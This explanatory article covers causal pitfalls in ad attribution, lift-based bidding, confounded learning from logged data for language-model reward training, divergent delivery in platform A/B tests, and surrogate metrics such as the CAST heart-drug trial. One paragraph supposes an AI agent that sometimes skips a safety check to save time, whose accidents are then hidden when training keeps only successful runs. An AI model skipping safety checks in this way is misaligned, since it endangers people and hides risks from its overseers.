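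In their example, an advertiser pays the platform $100 for each credited purchase. Under the last-touch rule, a platform gets full credit for a purchase if it showed the customer the last relevant ad, even if she didn't click. Two people, Clara and Dan (the names are not from the paper), are about to load a page. Clara has a 4% chance of buying if she sees the ad and a 3% chance if she doesn't. Dan's chances are 2% and 0.1%. Other advertisers have bid $3.50 for each of them.

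A platform that sets its bids by multiplying the chance of a purchase by $100 will bid $4 for Clara and $2 for Dan. Lift-based bidding instead makes each bid proportional to the ad's effect, τ(x), which is 1 percentage point for Clara and 1.9 for Dan. The platform might then bid $2 for Clara and $3.80 for Dan.

| Bid based on | Who sees the ad | Expected purchases by both people | Platform's expected income | Platform's expected profit |
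|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase probability | Clara | 0.041 | $4.00 | $0.50 |
| Lift | Dan | 0.050 | $2.00 | −$1.50 |

The advertiser gets more purchases and pays less when Dan sees the ad, but the platform loses $1.50.

Xu and colleagues prove a more general result for two platforms that bid against each other on behalf of the same advertiser. The first bids α times the purchase probability p, and the second bids β times the lift. The winner of each auction pays the loser's bid.

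1. When the second platform wins, it pays αp and expects p credited purchases, so each credit costs it α.
2. When the first platform wins, it pays less than its own bid of αp for p expected credits, so each credit costs it less than α.
3. If the two platforms end up with equal credit, the second has therefore paid more for it, even though its ads produce more purchases for the advertiser.

They tested this on Yahoo's bidding platform by dividing users at random into three equal groups. One group saw no ads from the five participating advertisers. In the other two, Yahoo bid on either purchase probability or lift. The two bidders spent equal budgets, and because advertisers paid for each credited action, they also earned equal credit. Adding up the results for the five advertisers gives these totals:

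| | Bid on probability | Bid on lift |
|---|---|---|
| Credited actions | 1,070 | 1,070 |
| Actions beyond those in the group without ads | 1,406 | 3,672 |
| Cost of ad space | $57,009 | $62,291 |

The two bidders performed equally well by attribution, and the lift bidder cost Yahoo 9% more. The comparison with the group that saw no ads shows that the lift bidder caused about 2.6 times as many actions as the other bidder. It did better for all five advertisers, but for one the totals were 1,509 and 1,477, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One advertiser accounted for almost three-quarters of the lift bidder's extra actions.

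For one advertiser, attribution credited the probability bidder with 240 actions when the bidder had caused about 39. For another, it credited the bidder with 500 when the bidder had caused about 1,100. Dividing credited actions by a fixed number would not have corrected both errors.

Xu and colleagues recommend that advertisers instead pay platforms for each purchase in proportion to lift divided by purchase probability. A platform that maximizes its own profit will then bid on lift. The platform's share of the credit is 25% for Clara and 95% for Dan. If the advertiser pays $200 for full credit, the platform earns an expected $2 from showing Clara the ad and $3.80 from showing it to Dan. The platform will now bid more for Dan and make an expected profit of $0.30. The advertiser pays $200 for each extra purchase, compared with $400 when it paid for credited purchases and the ad went to Clara.

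Lift-based bidding can cost a platform less than conventional bidding. *Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2020) reports a live test in which a lift-based bidder won ad space and obtained conversions at 24% to 30% of a conventional bidder's cost. Most rival platforms were competing for the same likely buyers, so other people were cheap to reach. This advantage would shrink if the rivals also bid on lift.

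Adoption was still slow. In *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System*, Moriwaki (2022) blames this partly on billing rules that made the method less profitable for platforms and partly on advertisers' limited knowledge of its benefits. Moriwaki, who works for the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent, designed a version that works under existing billing rules and found it the most profitable option for both platforms and advertisers.

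### Small effects and noisy sales

An advertiser who suspects that attribution is wrong may struggle to check it. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large experiments in which American retailers and financial brokerages spent a total of $2.8 million on ads. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. According to a World Bank blog post on an earlier version of the paper, only 10 of the experiments were large enough to detect whether the ads had any effect, and only 3 could distinguish a return of 0% from one of 50%.

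Individual purchases vary by far more than the cost of an ad. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of sales was commonly ten times the average. Suppose customers spend an average of $10 during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $100. If the ads cost 20 cents a person and half of each sale is profit, they must raise average sales by 40 cents to break even and by 60 cents for a 50% return.

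With a million people each in the treated and control groups, the standard error of the difference in sales is about 14 cents. The 20-cent gap between breaking even and a very good return is only 1.4 standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval for the return is about 139 percentage points wide.

Comparing people who saw the ads with people who didn't would provide plenty of data, but a slight difference between the groups could make the result badly wrong. If those who saw the ads would have spent 4% more anyway, ads with no effect would appear to break even.

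### Corrections that do not recover the effect

Analysts try to remove such differences by adjusting for everything they know about each person. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) checked these adjustments against 15 experiments on Facebook. Facebook had randomly selected which users were eligible to see each advertiser's campaign, so the researchers could measure its effect experimentally. They then set the control group aside and tried to estimate the effect from the eligible users alone, comparing those who saw the ads with those who did not.

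In half of the experiments, every method's estimate of the increase in purchases was off by a factor of three. Most of the errors were overestimates. People who spend more time online see more ads and also have more opportunities to buy, and Facebook's system favored people it predicted would convert.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including some of Facebook's own predictions of who would convert. One method, propensity matching, compared people with a similar predicted chance of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, predicted both who would see the ad and who would convert, then looked for a relationship between the parts that the predictions missed. The median estimated increases in conversions were:

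| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method's median estimate for final steps was nearly five times too high. Gordon and colleagues attribute the failure more to missing data than to the models. To correct for who sees an ad, an analyst needs the information the platform had at each auction, but platforms rarely store it because they run so many auctions. Both methods did better in campaigns aimed at new customers, who seldom convert without an ad, than in those aimed at people who had already visited the advertiser.

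Few firms ran experiments that would have revealed these errors. In a presentation to the US Federal Trade Commission, Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) said that many firms avoided such experiments because ad platforms had technical limitations, withholding ads seemed wasteful, and adjusted comparisons seemed good enough. The Facebook results show that adjusted comparisons were not good enough, at least for the kind of data Facebook kept.

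The people best placed to run an experiment also have reasons not to. A platform that earns money for each credited purchase may lose income if its client starts paying only for extra purchases. A marketing manager at the shoe shop who has reported 350 sales from ads would have to explain why the true number is 80, and might lose part of the budget. The error can continue without anyone acting dishonestly, because the software, the platform and the manager all appear successful when judged by credited sales.

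### Platforms that optimize predicted incrementality

By 2025, the largest advertising companies were promoting causal measurement themselves. Google announced in *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025) that advertisers could now run an experiment for $5,000 that might once have cost more than $100,000. Many more firms can now afford experiments, but the results are still noisy, and a $5,000 campaign will usually detect only a large effect. Google recommends using experiments alongside attribution, not in place of it. Its help page *About Meridian and incremental attribution methodologies (alpha)* describes an early version of a system that estimates which individual conversions ads caused.

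Amazon now combines randomized trials with machine-learning models to divide credit for a purchase among several ads. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which credits each ad in proportion to its likely contribution.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, went further by letting advertisers optimize for predicted causal effect. *Incremental Attribution Explained* (Loomer, 2025) says that Meta announced incremental attribution in late 2024 and introduced it in spring 2025. According to AnyTrack, which sells tracking software, Meta uses models to predict whether an ad caused each conversion and reports only the conversions that the ad is predicted to have caused. Meta's documentation, quoted by Social Media Today, says that the choice between standard and incremental attribution also "informs ad delivery". Choosing the incremental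 model therefore changes who sees the ads as well as what is reported.

Standard attribution was still Meta's default in 2026, according to TheOptimizer's *How Meta Ads Attribution Actually Works in 2026*. This setting credits an ad with purchases made up to seven days after a click or one day after a view. So unless advertisers change it, Meta still looks for people who will buy soon after seeing an ad.

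The best public evidence on this kind of model comes from *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023). Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer trained a model on 2,226 Meta experiments to predict how many extra conversions a campaign produces per dollar. The model's inputs include the campaign's budget, click rate and last-click conversions. Like the calibrated outcome scores in the Criteo tests, a last-click count can help predict an effect once experiments have shown how the two are related.

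On campaigns not used to fit it, the model explained 88% of the variation in extra conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for last click. The gap was smaller for decisions about whether a campaign had justified its cost. Decisions based on the model matched those based on experiments in 88% to 92% of campaigns, and decisions based on last click matched them in 80% to 88%.

Amazon uses a version of this method in its attribution system, and Gordon and colleagues say that Meta independently developed a similar one for incremental attribution. Two of the three also hold appointments at Amazon, and the third works at Meta. Their test measured the effects of whole campaigns, while Meta's product has to evaluate individual conversions and determine who sees an ad.

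There is little published evidence for that use. Meta says advertisers in its own tests got over 20% more incremental conversions on average, as Loomer reports in *Meta Announces Incremental Conversions Attribution Setting*. *We Tested Meta's New Incremental Attribution setting on $1M in Ad Spend*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, examined $1.05 million of spending in April 2025, but it compared how many conversions each setting reported. This can show that the incremental count is lower, but not that it is correct or that optimizing for it causes more sales. An advertiser could test both by repeating Yahoo's design, with one random group for each setting and a third that sees no ads.

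Platforms also need to keep running experiments after they adopt such a model. When Gordon and colleagues applied theirs to campaigns from years not in its training data, the share of variation it explained fell by about 21 percentage points. A system that uses predictions to choose who sees an ad will also tend to select people whose response the model overestimates. Only a fresh holdout can show how many of the predicted extra sales the ads caused.

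## Learning an action's value from logged data

Attribution goes wrong because it doesn't compare outcomes with and without an ad. A system that learns from logged data can make this comparison and still get it wrong because of confounding, as in the example of the bank that mailed its loyal customers.

In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) gives the example of a language model that writes titles for Airbnb listings. Listings with "affordable" in the title may get more reservations because they are cheap. A model trained on this data might then describe a luxury riverside property as affordable.

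Suppose half of a site's listings are cheap and half are expensive. Owners put "affordable" in the titles of 80% of the cheap listings and 10% of the expensive ones. The word has no effect on bookings of cheap listings, but it puts some guests off expensive ones.

| Share of nights booked | With "affordable" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap listings | 30% | 30% |
| Expensive listings | 8% | 10% |
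| All listings, in the records | 27.6% | 13.6% |
| All listings, if the site assigned the word at random | 19% | 20% |

In the records, the word appears to double bookings, but its true average effect is to lower them by one point. If Y is the outcome, a the action and u the unrecorded common cause (here, price), the two averages are

in the records: E[Y | a] = Σ E[Y | a, u] · P(u | a)

under random assignment: E[Y | do(a)] = Σ E[Y | a, u] · P(u),

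with each sum taken over the values of u. The two differ only in their weights. The records give cheap listings more weight among titles with the word, because that is where owners used it.

Training a language model against a reward model fitted to such records adds to the problem. Some titles get high scores because they attract guests and others because the owners of popular listings tend to use them, and training for the highest score will favor both kinds.

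In 1978, the decision theorists Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew the same distinction between two kinds of expected utility. One weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs an act, and measures how welcome the news of that act would be. The other weights each outcome by the probability that the act would bring it about, and measures the act's efficacy. The word "affordable" in a title is good news about bookings because it suggests a low price, but adding the word does not lower the price. The two kinds of utility agree here for anyone who knows the price, so this is not one of the unusual cases in which philosophers still disagree about which kind should guide choice.

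### When a model treats its own action as evidence

Sequence models, such as language models, learn to predict the next item in a series. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how such a model can go wrong when it starts to act. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. The records show the expert opening each box half the time and always finding a prize.

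A model trained on these records has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because a prize followed every choice in its training data. The true chance is one half, since the model's choice, unlike the expert's, isn't evidence of where the prize is.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They also imagine a fast-food chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then takes its own sentence as evidence that they are. Their remedy is to have the model learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. If θ is the location of the prize and o is what the box turns out to contain, the two ways of updating are

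after the expert's action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

after the model's own action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the chance that an expert would choose this box if the prize were at θ. A developer has to know which variables cause which to apply this formula. No correction is needed if the model's input includes everything the expert saw, because the expert's choice then adds no information about where the prize is.

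### Luck that looks like skill

Some sequence models, such as the Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learn which actions preceded a given score. When a user asks for a high score, the model takes the actions that usually came before one. Ortega and colleagues pointed out that asking for a score can produce the same delusion, because the request acts as false evidence about the situation.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrated the failure with a simple gambling game. A safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time, but its large losses bring its average to −2.5. The records contain these two actions and another bad gamble equally often.

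Among the records that ended with a payoff of exactly 1, two-thirds show the safe action and one-third show the first gamble. A model asked for a payoff of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time, and its average payoff will be

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) ≈ −0.17.

More data will not help, because asking for a payoff of 1 excludes every record in which the gamble lost.

Paster and colleagues proposed a method that sorts the records into groups and trains the model on each group's average payoff. The groups must not reveal how chance events turned out, so one network assigns records to groups while another uses the group labels to predict what will happen next in the game. Training penalizes the first network whenever its labels improve the second network's predictions. In the gambling game, a suitable grouping puts all records of the same action together, both wins and losses.

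On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, the method scored 1.0 in the gambling game, 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, and 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. A model conditioned on high scores got −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57 in the same three games. An established method that estimates the average value of each action scored 1.0 in the gambling game, but only 0.61 in Connect Four and 0.70 in 2048.

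Developers could repeat this mistake with newer AI agents by training only on an agent's successful runs. Suppose an agent sometimes skips a safety check to save time, and this causes an accident one time in ten. The successful runs will include many skipped checks but none of the resulting accidents.

### The "Happy Monday" experiment

Loghmani tested whether confounding in ordinary web records could change what a language model writes. Users of Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, vote on answers, and AI developers have used such votes to teach models which answers are better. Answers posted on Mondays score higher than those posted on Fridays. Question scores follow the same pattern and rise and fall with page views, so the likely explanation is that more people visit the site early in the week.

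Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every answer posted on a Monday and used the data to train a small language model in two stages. The first, supervised training, taught it to imitate the answers. The second, direct preference optimization, used pairs of answers to the same question to make the higher-scoring one more probable relative to the other. After each stage, the model answered 3,000 new questions.

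| Training | Answers containing "Happy" | Answers containing "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Supervised training | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Supervised training, then preference optimization | 21.2% | 11.8% |

About 15% of the original answers came from a Monday, so supervised training roughly reproduced how often the greeting appeared. Preference optimization made "Happy" about 50% more common, although the greeting had nothing to do with an answer's quality. The training pairs favored Monday answers only slightly. When only one of the two answers came from a Monday, it won 958 times and lost 887 times, so it won 52% of the time.

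Counting "Monday" is probably the better way to measure the effect, because at least 9% of the final answers contained "Happy" without "Monday". By that count, the greeting became about 30% more common. Preference optimization may amplify any common opening even when votes don't favour it, so a further test could add a greeting to answers chosen at random.

### Headlines with and without an experiment

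We can't tell from the votes how much a model loses by learning from logs, because nobody knows which answers would have won a fair comparison. Fair comparisons do exist for headlines, because the news site Upworthy ran thousands of randomized tests in which different readers saw different headlines for the same story.

Loghmani trained one model on pairs of headlines from these tests. He trained another on only one headline from each test, to simulate the observational data Upworthy would have had without experiments. He then tested both models on identifying the better headline in pairs from other tests. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model trained on experimental data scored 0.82 and the model trained on observational data scored 0.74.

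Logged data was therefore still quite useful, and confounding may not explain the whole gap. The observational model learned from only about 26% as many headlines, and it learned to predict click rates rather than to compare headlines directly, as the other model did.

More specific evidence of confounding comes from how regularization, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, affected the observational model. Click rates at Upworthy rose and fell from month to month, whatever the headline. A model can predict clicks better by learning this pattern, but the pattern doesn't help it choose between two headlines for the same story. The model predicted click rates in new logs best with a penalty of 18,000, but picked winning headlines best with one of 50,000. At the higher penalty, its predictions also followed the monthly pattern less closely.

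A firm with only logged data would normally choose the setting that predicts new logs best, but here that would have produced a model that evaluated headlines less accurately. Loghmani also found that larger models generally needed stronger penalties, so a penalty that works for a small model may be too weak for a large one.

### Subtracting the effect of a confounder

To correct the records, Loghmani proposes a method called DeconfoundLM. It assumes that the outcome is a sum of separate parts:

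outcome = effect of the text and other features + effect of the confounder + noise.

The method estimates the confounder's effect, subtracts it from each outcome, and trains the reward model on what remains. The confounder's effect is hard to estimate because titles vary with price, which makes it easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Loghmani uses an instrumental variable, a quantity that changes the confounder but affects the outcome in no other way. For rental prices, the instrument might be a change in the owner's cleaning costs, provided that it affects guests only through the price.

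He tested the method on sports headlines with an artificial measure of success:

score = sentiment + 0.1 × popularity + noise.

The simulation defined a better headline as a more positive one. Popularity was highest for headlines that mentioned East Coast teams. In one version, popularity was otherwise unrelated to sentiment. In the other, it also fell by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment, as if sad events drew larger audiences. Substituting this into the formula gives a sentiment term of 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, so positive headlines appeared slightly harmful in the records.

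Loghmani then trained language models on different rewards and had each write 3,000 headlines. Before this training, the average sentiment was 0.48, and 613 headlines mentioned an East Coast team.

| Reward based on | Sentiment, popularity unrelated | Sentiment, popularity related | East Coast mentions, unrelated | East Coast mentions, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 | 466 | 466 |
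| Raw score | 0.73 | 0.49 | 1,190 | 1,119 |
| Raw score, with popularity as an extra input | 0.82 | 0.52 | 499 | 808 |
| Corrected score | 0.84 | 0.85 | 531 | 490 |

The model trained on the raw score learned to mention popular teams, which raised the score in the records but did not improve quality. Giving the reward model popularity as an input worked well in the easier version but failed in the harder one, while the correction worked in both.

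The simulation suited the method, since the confounder was recorded and its effect was a separate term in the sum. In the harder version, whether the correction is right depends on what causes what. It is right if sad events cause both gloomy headlines and large audiences, because a more positive headline is then an improvement. But if positive headlines themselves drive readers away, their total effect is −0.05, as the raw score has it. The same records fit both explanations. Loghmani acknowledges a similar uncertainty about Upworthy, where click rates may have changed from month to month partly because the editors changed.

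### Meta's ad-text model

Meta has used logged data to train a language model that rewrites advertisers' text (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*). Many advertisers had tried several texts for one ad while keeping the image, title and targeting criteria the same. The researchers paired these texts and labelled the one with the higher click rate in each pair as better. They trained a reward model on the pairs, then used it to train the language model. They added a penalty for length because the language model tended to write overly long ads.

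Comparing texts within one ad removes many confounders, such as the product's popularity and the quality of the picture, because these are the same for both texts.

In early 2024, Meta ran a ten-week live test with 34,849 American advertisers. It randomly assigned about half of them the new model and the rest a model trained to imitate curated ads. The new model raised advertisers' click rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03). Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that training on past performance increased clicks, though clicks are only a stand-in for purchases.

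It is weaker evidence that the texts themselves were more persuasive. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best. A wider choice of versions could raise the click rate even if the average text was no better.

The two texts in a training pair can reach different people even with the same targeting criteria, because Meta's software chooses who sees each one. A text may therefore win a pair because of its audience.

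### An "A/B test" with two different audiences

Ad platforms let advertisers compare two ads in what they call an A/B test. The platform randomly makes each user eligible for one ad or the other. Its delivery algorithm then decides which eligible users see each ad, partly by predicting who will respond to it. The two ads can therefore reach different audiences, which researchers call divergent delivery.

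*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) describes a landscaper who tests an ad about beautiful gardens against one about saving water. The worse ad can win such a test. In the following example, whose numbers are not from the paper, the ad platform's algorithm shows the beauty ad mostly to craft enthusiasts and the water ad mostly to nature lovers.

| | Beauty ad | Water ad |
|---|---|---|
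| Click rate among nature lovers | 5% | 4% |
| Click rate among craft enthusiasts | 2% | 1% |
| Nature lovers' share of the audience | 20% | 80% |
| Overall click rate | 2.6% | 3.4% |

Both groups prefer the beauty ad, but the water ad wins the test because nature lovers click more on either ad. A model trained on such results would learn to write about saving water.

Braun and Schwartz observed divergent delivery in 2018 while testing recruitment ads on Facebook for the City of Detroit. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw ads for patrol officers. An analyst could adjust for these small gaps, but balancing the audiences by age and gender would not be enough, because the algorithm also uses information that the advertiser never sees.

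A holdout for each ad measures that ad's causal effect on the people the algorithm chose for it. If the people chosen for the two ads differ, the measured effects may differ even when the ads are equally good, so the holdouts don't make the ads comparable either.

In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests. They compared the audiences on demographics, activity and the data that Meta uses to target ads, and the averages differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation in 22% of comparisons. In 3,204 tests that compared an ad with a holdout, the share was only 0.16%. The algorithm chooses people for a holdout in the same way as for the ad, but Meta doesn't show them the ad.

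Some of the imbalance arose because many advertisers deliberately gave their two ads different budgets or target audiences. Among tests with matching settings, the figure was 14% when the goal was conversions and 5% when it was awareness. An algorithm that targets likely buyers is more likely to deliver two ads differently than one that maximizes reach.

Four of the five researchers work for Meta, and they defend divergent delivery as intentional. An advertiser who will run the winning ad on the same platform may want to know how the ad and its audience perform together. This defence is reasonable, but it does not help someone who wants to use the text elsewhere or learn what makes it effective. In the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), Braun and Schwartz say they are concerned about people who present the results as if they came from balanced experiments,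 not about the tests themselves.

Burtch and colleagues found that advertisers can reduce the imbalance by giving both ads the same budget, schedule and target audience, a goal of reaching many people, and a fixed place on the page, and by showing each person an ad about once. Only three of the tests met the strictest version of these conditions that the researchers could check. They found 17 more such tests from earlier years and ran one of their own, and saw no clear sign of imbalance in any of the three sets. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on how comments under social media posts affect readers, followed this advice and took further precautions.

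### Confounding by who writes the prompts

Chatbot developers often learn what people want by showing them two answers and asking which is better. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses this as a causal problem in which the prompt and the two answers are the treatment and the person's choice is the outcome.

If people write their own prompts, the treatment isn't random. Doctors ask technical questions, get answers full of medical terms, and tend to like those answers. A reward model trained on the doctors' choices may then favour technical language for patients who ask similar questions.

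To interpret such data causally, the researchers assume that nothing unrecorded affects both the texts people see and the answers they prefer. They also need every combination of prompt and answers to have some chance of appearing. No dataset can cover every possible text, so they assume that preferences depend on a limited set of features, such as truthfulness and length, and that every combination of those features can occur.

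They tested the second requirement with simulated preferences that depended on how truthful an answer was and how well it followed instructions. When they raised the correlation between these two features in the training data from 0 to 0.9, the reward model's accuracy on answers that were high in one and low in the other fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Its accuracy on answers that resembled the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so testing only on similar data would have missed most of the decline.

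In another experiment, some simulated users wanted helpful answers and others wanted harmless ones. When each group wrote only its own kind of prompt, every reward model tested was less than 55% accurate at predicting one group's choices on the other group's prompts. When the prompts overlapped, the best model was one trained to discard information about which group had written a prompt while keeping information that predicted the group's choices. This correction requires the developer to know what each user wants. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices or inferring their aims from other data.

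### Correcting for who gives feedback

Companies can also learn from what users do without being asked, such as copying an answer. But satisfied users don't always copy. Suppose 60% of users like a chatbot's factual answers, and 80% of those users copy them. In casual conversation, 90% like the replies, but only 10% of those users copy them. If nobody copies a reply they dislike, the copy rates are 48% and 9%, so a reward model that treats copying as approval will rank the factual answers above the casual replies, even though more users like the casual replies.

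Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address this with two predictions for each answer: the chance p that the user likes it, and the chance q that a user who likes it would act. If the user did not copy the answer, the chance that she liked it anyway is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

This is 23% for the factual answers and 89% for casual conversation. The method counts each uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked in these proportions, updates both predictions, and repeats.

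The researchers prove that the method is unbiased if these proportions are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the copy rate directly gives only the product pq. A copy rate of 48% could mean that 60% of users like an answer and 80% of those act, or the reverse. Separating the two requires a further assumption about how liking and acting vary between answers. The method produced accurate reward models in experiments, but Wang and colleagues simulated the copying from datasets of rated answers, so the results don't show that it would work with real users.

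### Randomizing some of the actions

A developer who makes some new choices at random doesn't have to model the old ones. If the system records the probability of each action, an analyst can weight the results as in the policy evaluations described earlier. This works only if each action of interest has some chance of being chosen and the random choice determines what people see.

A system can't randomize over every possible text, but it can choose at random among a few candidates or vary one feature at a time. The rental site could add "affordable" to some titles and not others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend this kind of deliberate variation over further changes to reward model design. The drawback is that some guests will see titles that the site expects to do worse.

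Email is well suited to such experiments because the sender decides who gets which message. Loghmani cites 2024 work in which Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra trained a language model on randomized email tests, and its subject lines got more clicks than those written by people. Such experiments are harder on ad platforms because the delivery algorithm still affects who sees each ad after random assignment. Jiang and colleagues suggest retraining their ad-text model on the results of its own ads, including text styles absent from the old records. This would broaden the data, but unless Meta also controls who sees each text, a new style could still succeed because of its audience.

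## Metrics that predict the goal but do not move it

A firm that randomizes its actions can learn their effects, but it still has to choose which outcome to measure. The outcome it cares about is often slow, rare or noisy, so it measures a quicker metric that correlates with it. For example, the newsletter team aims for more opens when it wants more sales, which is a case of causal Goodhart.

### Correlation across people and across actions

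Suppose readers differ in their interest in the firm's products, U, which affects both how many emails they open, M, and how much they spend, Y. The team tries a new subject line on a random half of them, so T is 1 for readers who get it and 0 for the rest:

M = U + αT + noise

Y = U + βT + noise.

Here α is the subject line's effect on opens and β is its effect on spending. Let U have a variance of 4 and each noise term, independent of everything else, a variance of 1. Among readers who get the same subject line, the correlation between opens and spending is

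4 / √(5 × 5) = 0.8.

Opens therefore predict spending very well. But suppose the team tests hundreds of subject lines, none of which changes anyone's interest in the products. Some raise opens much more than others. A few affect spending slightly, perhaps by mentioning a sale, but these are no more likely than the rest to raise opens. The correlation between α and β across subject lines is then zero, even though the correlation between M and Y across readers is 0.8.

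The correlation between effects on opens and effects on spending depends on which changes the firm tests. If it tested better products instead of subject lines, each improvement would raise U, which would raise both opens and spending, so opens would be a good proxy for spending. But the goal of raising opens gives no reason to prefer better products, and subject lines are cheaper to change.

### The heart drugs that raised deaths

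Medical researchers call a measure that stands in for an outcome such as death a surrogate endpoint. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease, and they had drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether doing so after a heart attack would improve survival, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains.

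CAST enrolled patients only if one of the drugs could suppress their irregular heartbeats, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs early and could not explain why they were so dangerous.

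*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs to illustrate the surrogate paradox. In this paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. We can see how this happens by splitting a treatment's effect on the outcome into two parts:

β = bα + γ.

The treatment improves the surrogate by α, each unit of improvement in the surrogate improves the outcome by b, and γ is the treatment's effect on the outcome by other routes. The paradox occurs if γ is negative and larger in magnitude than bα. For subject lines, b is zero. For the heart drugs, b may have been positive, but γ must then have been harmful enough to outweigh bα.

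Harmful side effects do not always make a surrogate useless for comparing treatments. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* considers a cancer drug that carries a long-term risk of lethal toxicity. If this risk is unrelated to how much a drug improves the surrogate, larger improvements in the surrogate still predict larger gains in survival. If the toxicity grows in proportion to the benefit, the harm can cancel the benefit, and improvements in the surrogate then do not predict gains in survival. Researchers have to compare effects across many trials to find out which is true.

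The paradox can also arise without side effects. Suppose a drug prevents one irregular beat an hour in 90% of patients, for whom such beats are harmless, and causes two more an hour in the other 10%, for whom they are dangerous. The drug lowers the average by 0.7 beats an hour but increases deaths.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Its main condition is that once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing the treatment gives no further information about the outcome:

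P(Y | M, T) = P(Y | M).

Email opens fail this test because, among readers who opened the same number of emails, those who got catchier subject lines will spend less on average. The subject lines prompted some of their opens, so these readers tend to be less interested in the products than the others.

The criterion can also reject a good surrogate. Even if opening emails did raise spending, readers who opened the same number of emails would still differ in interest, so email opens would still fail the test. More seriously, researchers can apply the criterion only to a treatment whose effect on the real outcome they have already measured. A surrogate that passes for one drug may fail for another with different side effects.

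### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Technology companies run so many experiments that they can directly compare effects on different metrics. They usually have a "north star", a metric such as long-term revenue that they want every change to improve, but most changes affect it too little for one experiment to detect. They therefore look for a more sensitive metric on which the effects of past changes have matched the effects on the north star.

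ShareChat, a short-video platform, may find that a change produces more views but fewer engagements, or slightly more skips but slightly more shares. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) proposes using the company's past experiments to count how often each metric detects an effect that isn't there, misses a real one, or moves in the wrong direction. A metric that often moves in the wrong direction is worse than one that often misses real effects, because it leads the company to adopt harmful changes.

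A company can also combine several metrics into one score, with weights chosen from past experiments, as in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023). *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) suggests keeping the north star in the decision even when it is noisy. If P̂ and Ŷ are a change's estimated effects on the proxy and the north star, the company judges the change by

a·P̂ + (1 − a)·Ŷ.

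The weight a should be larger if the true effects on the two metrics have varied together in past experiments. In simulations, combining the metrics could lead to significantly better decisions than using either alone.

The difficulty is that a company never sees true effects, only estimates. Both estimates in an experiment come from the same people. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic readers, it will open more emails and also spend more. With n people in each group,

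covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (2/n) × covariance across people.

This error can bring back the correlation that the company was trying to avoid. Suppose the newsletter team runs its experiments with 10,000 readers in each group, and the true effects on opens and spending are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01 respectively. The estimated effects will still have a correlation of about 0.64. With a million readers in each group, that correlation falls to about 0.04.

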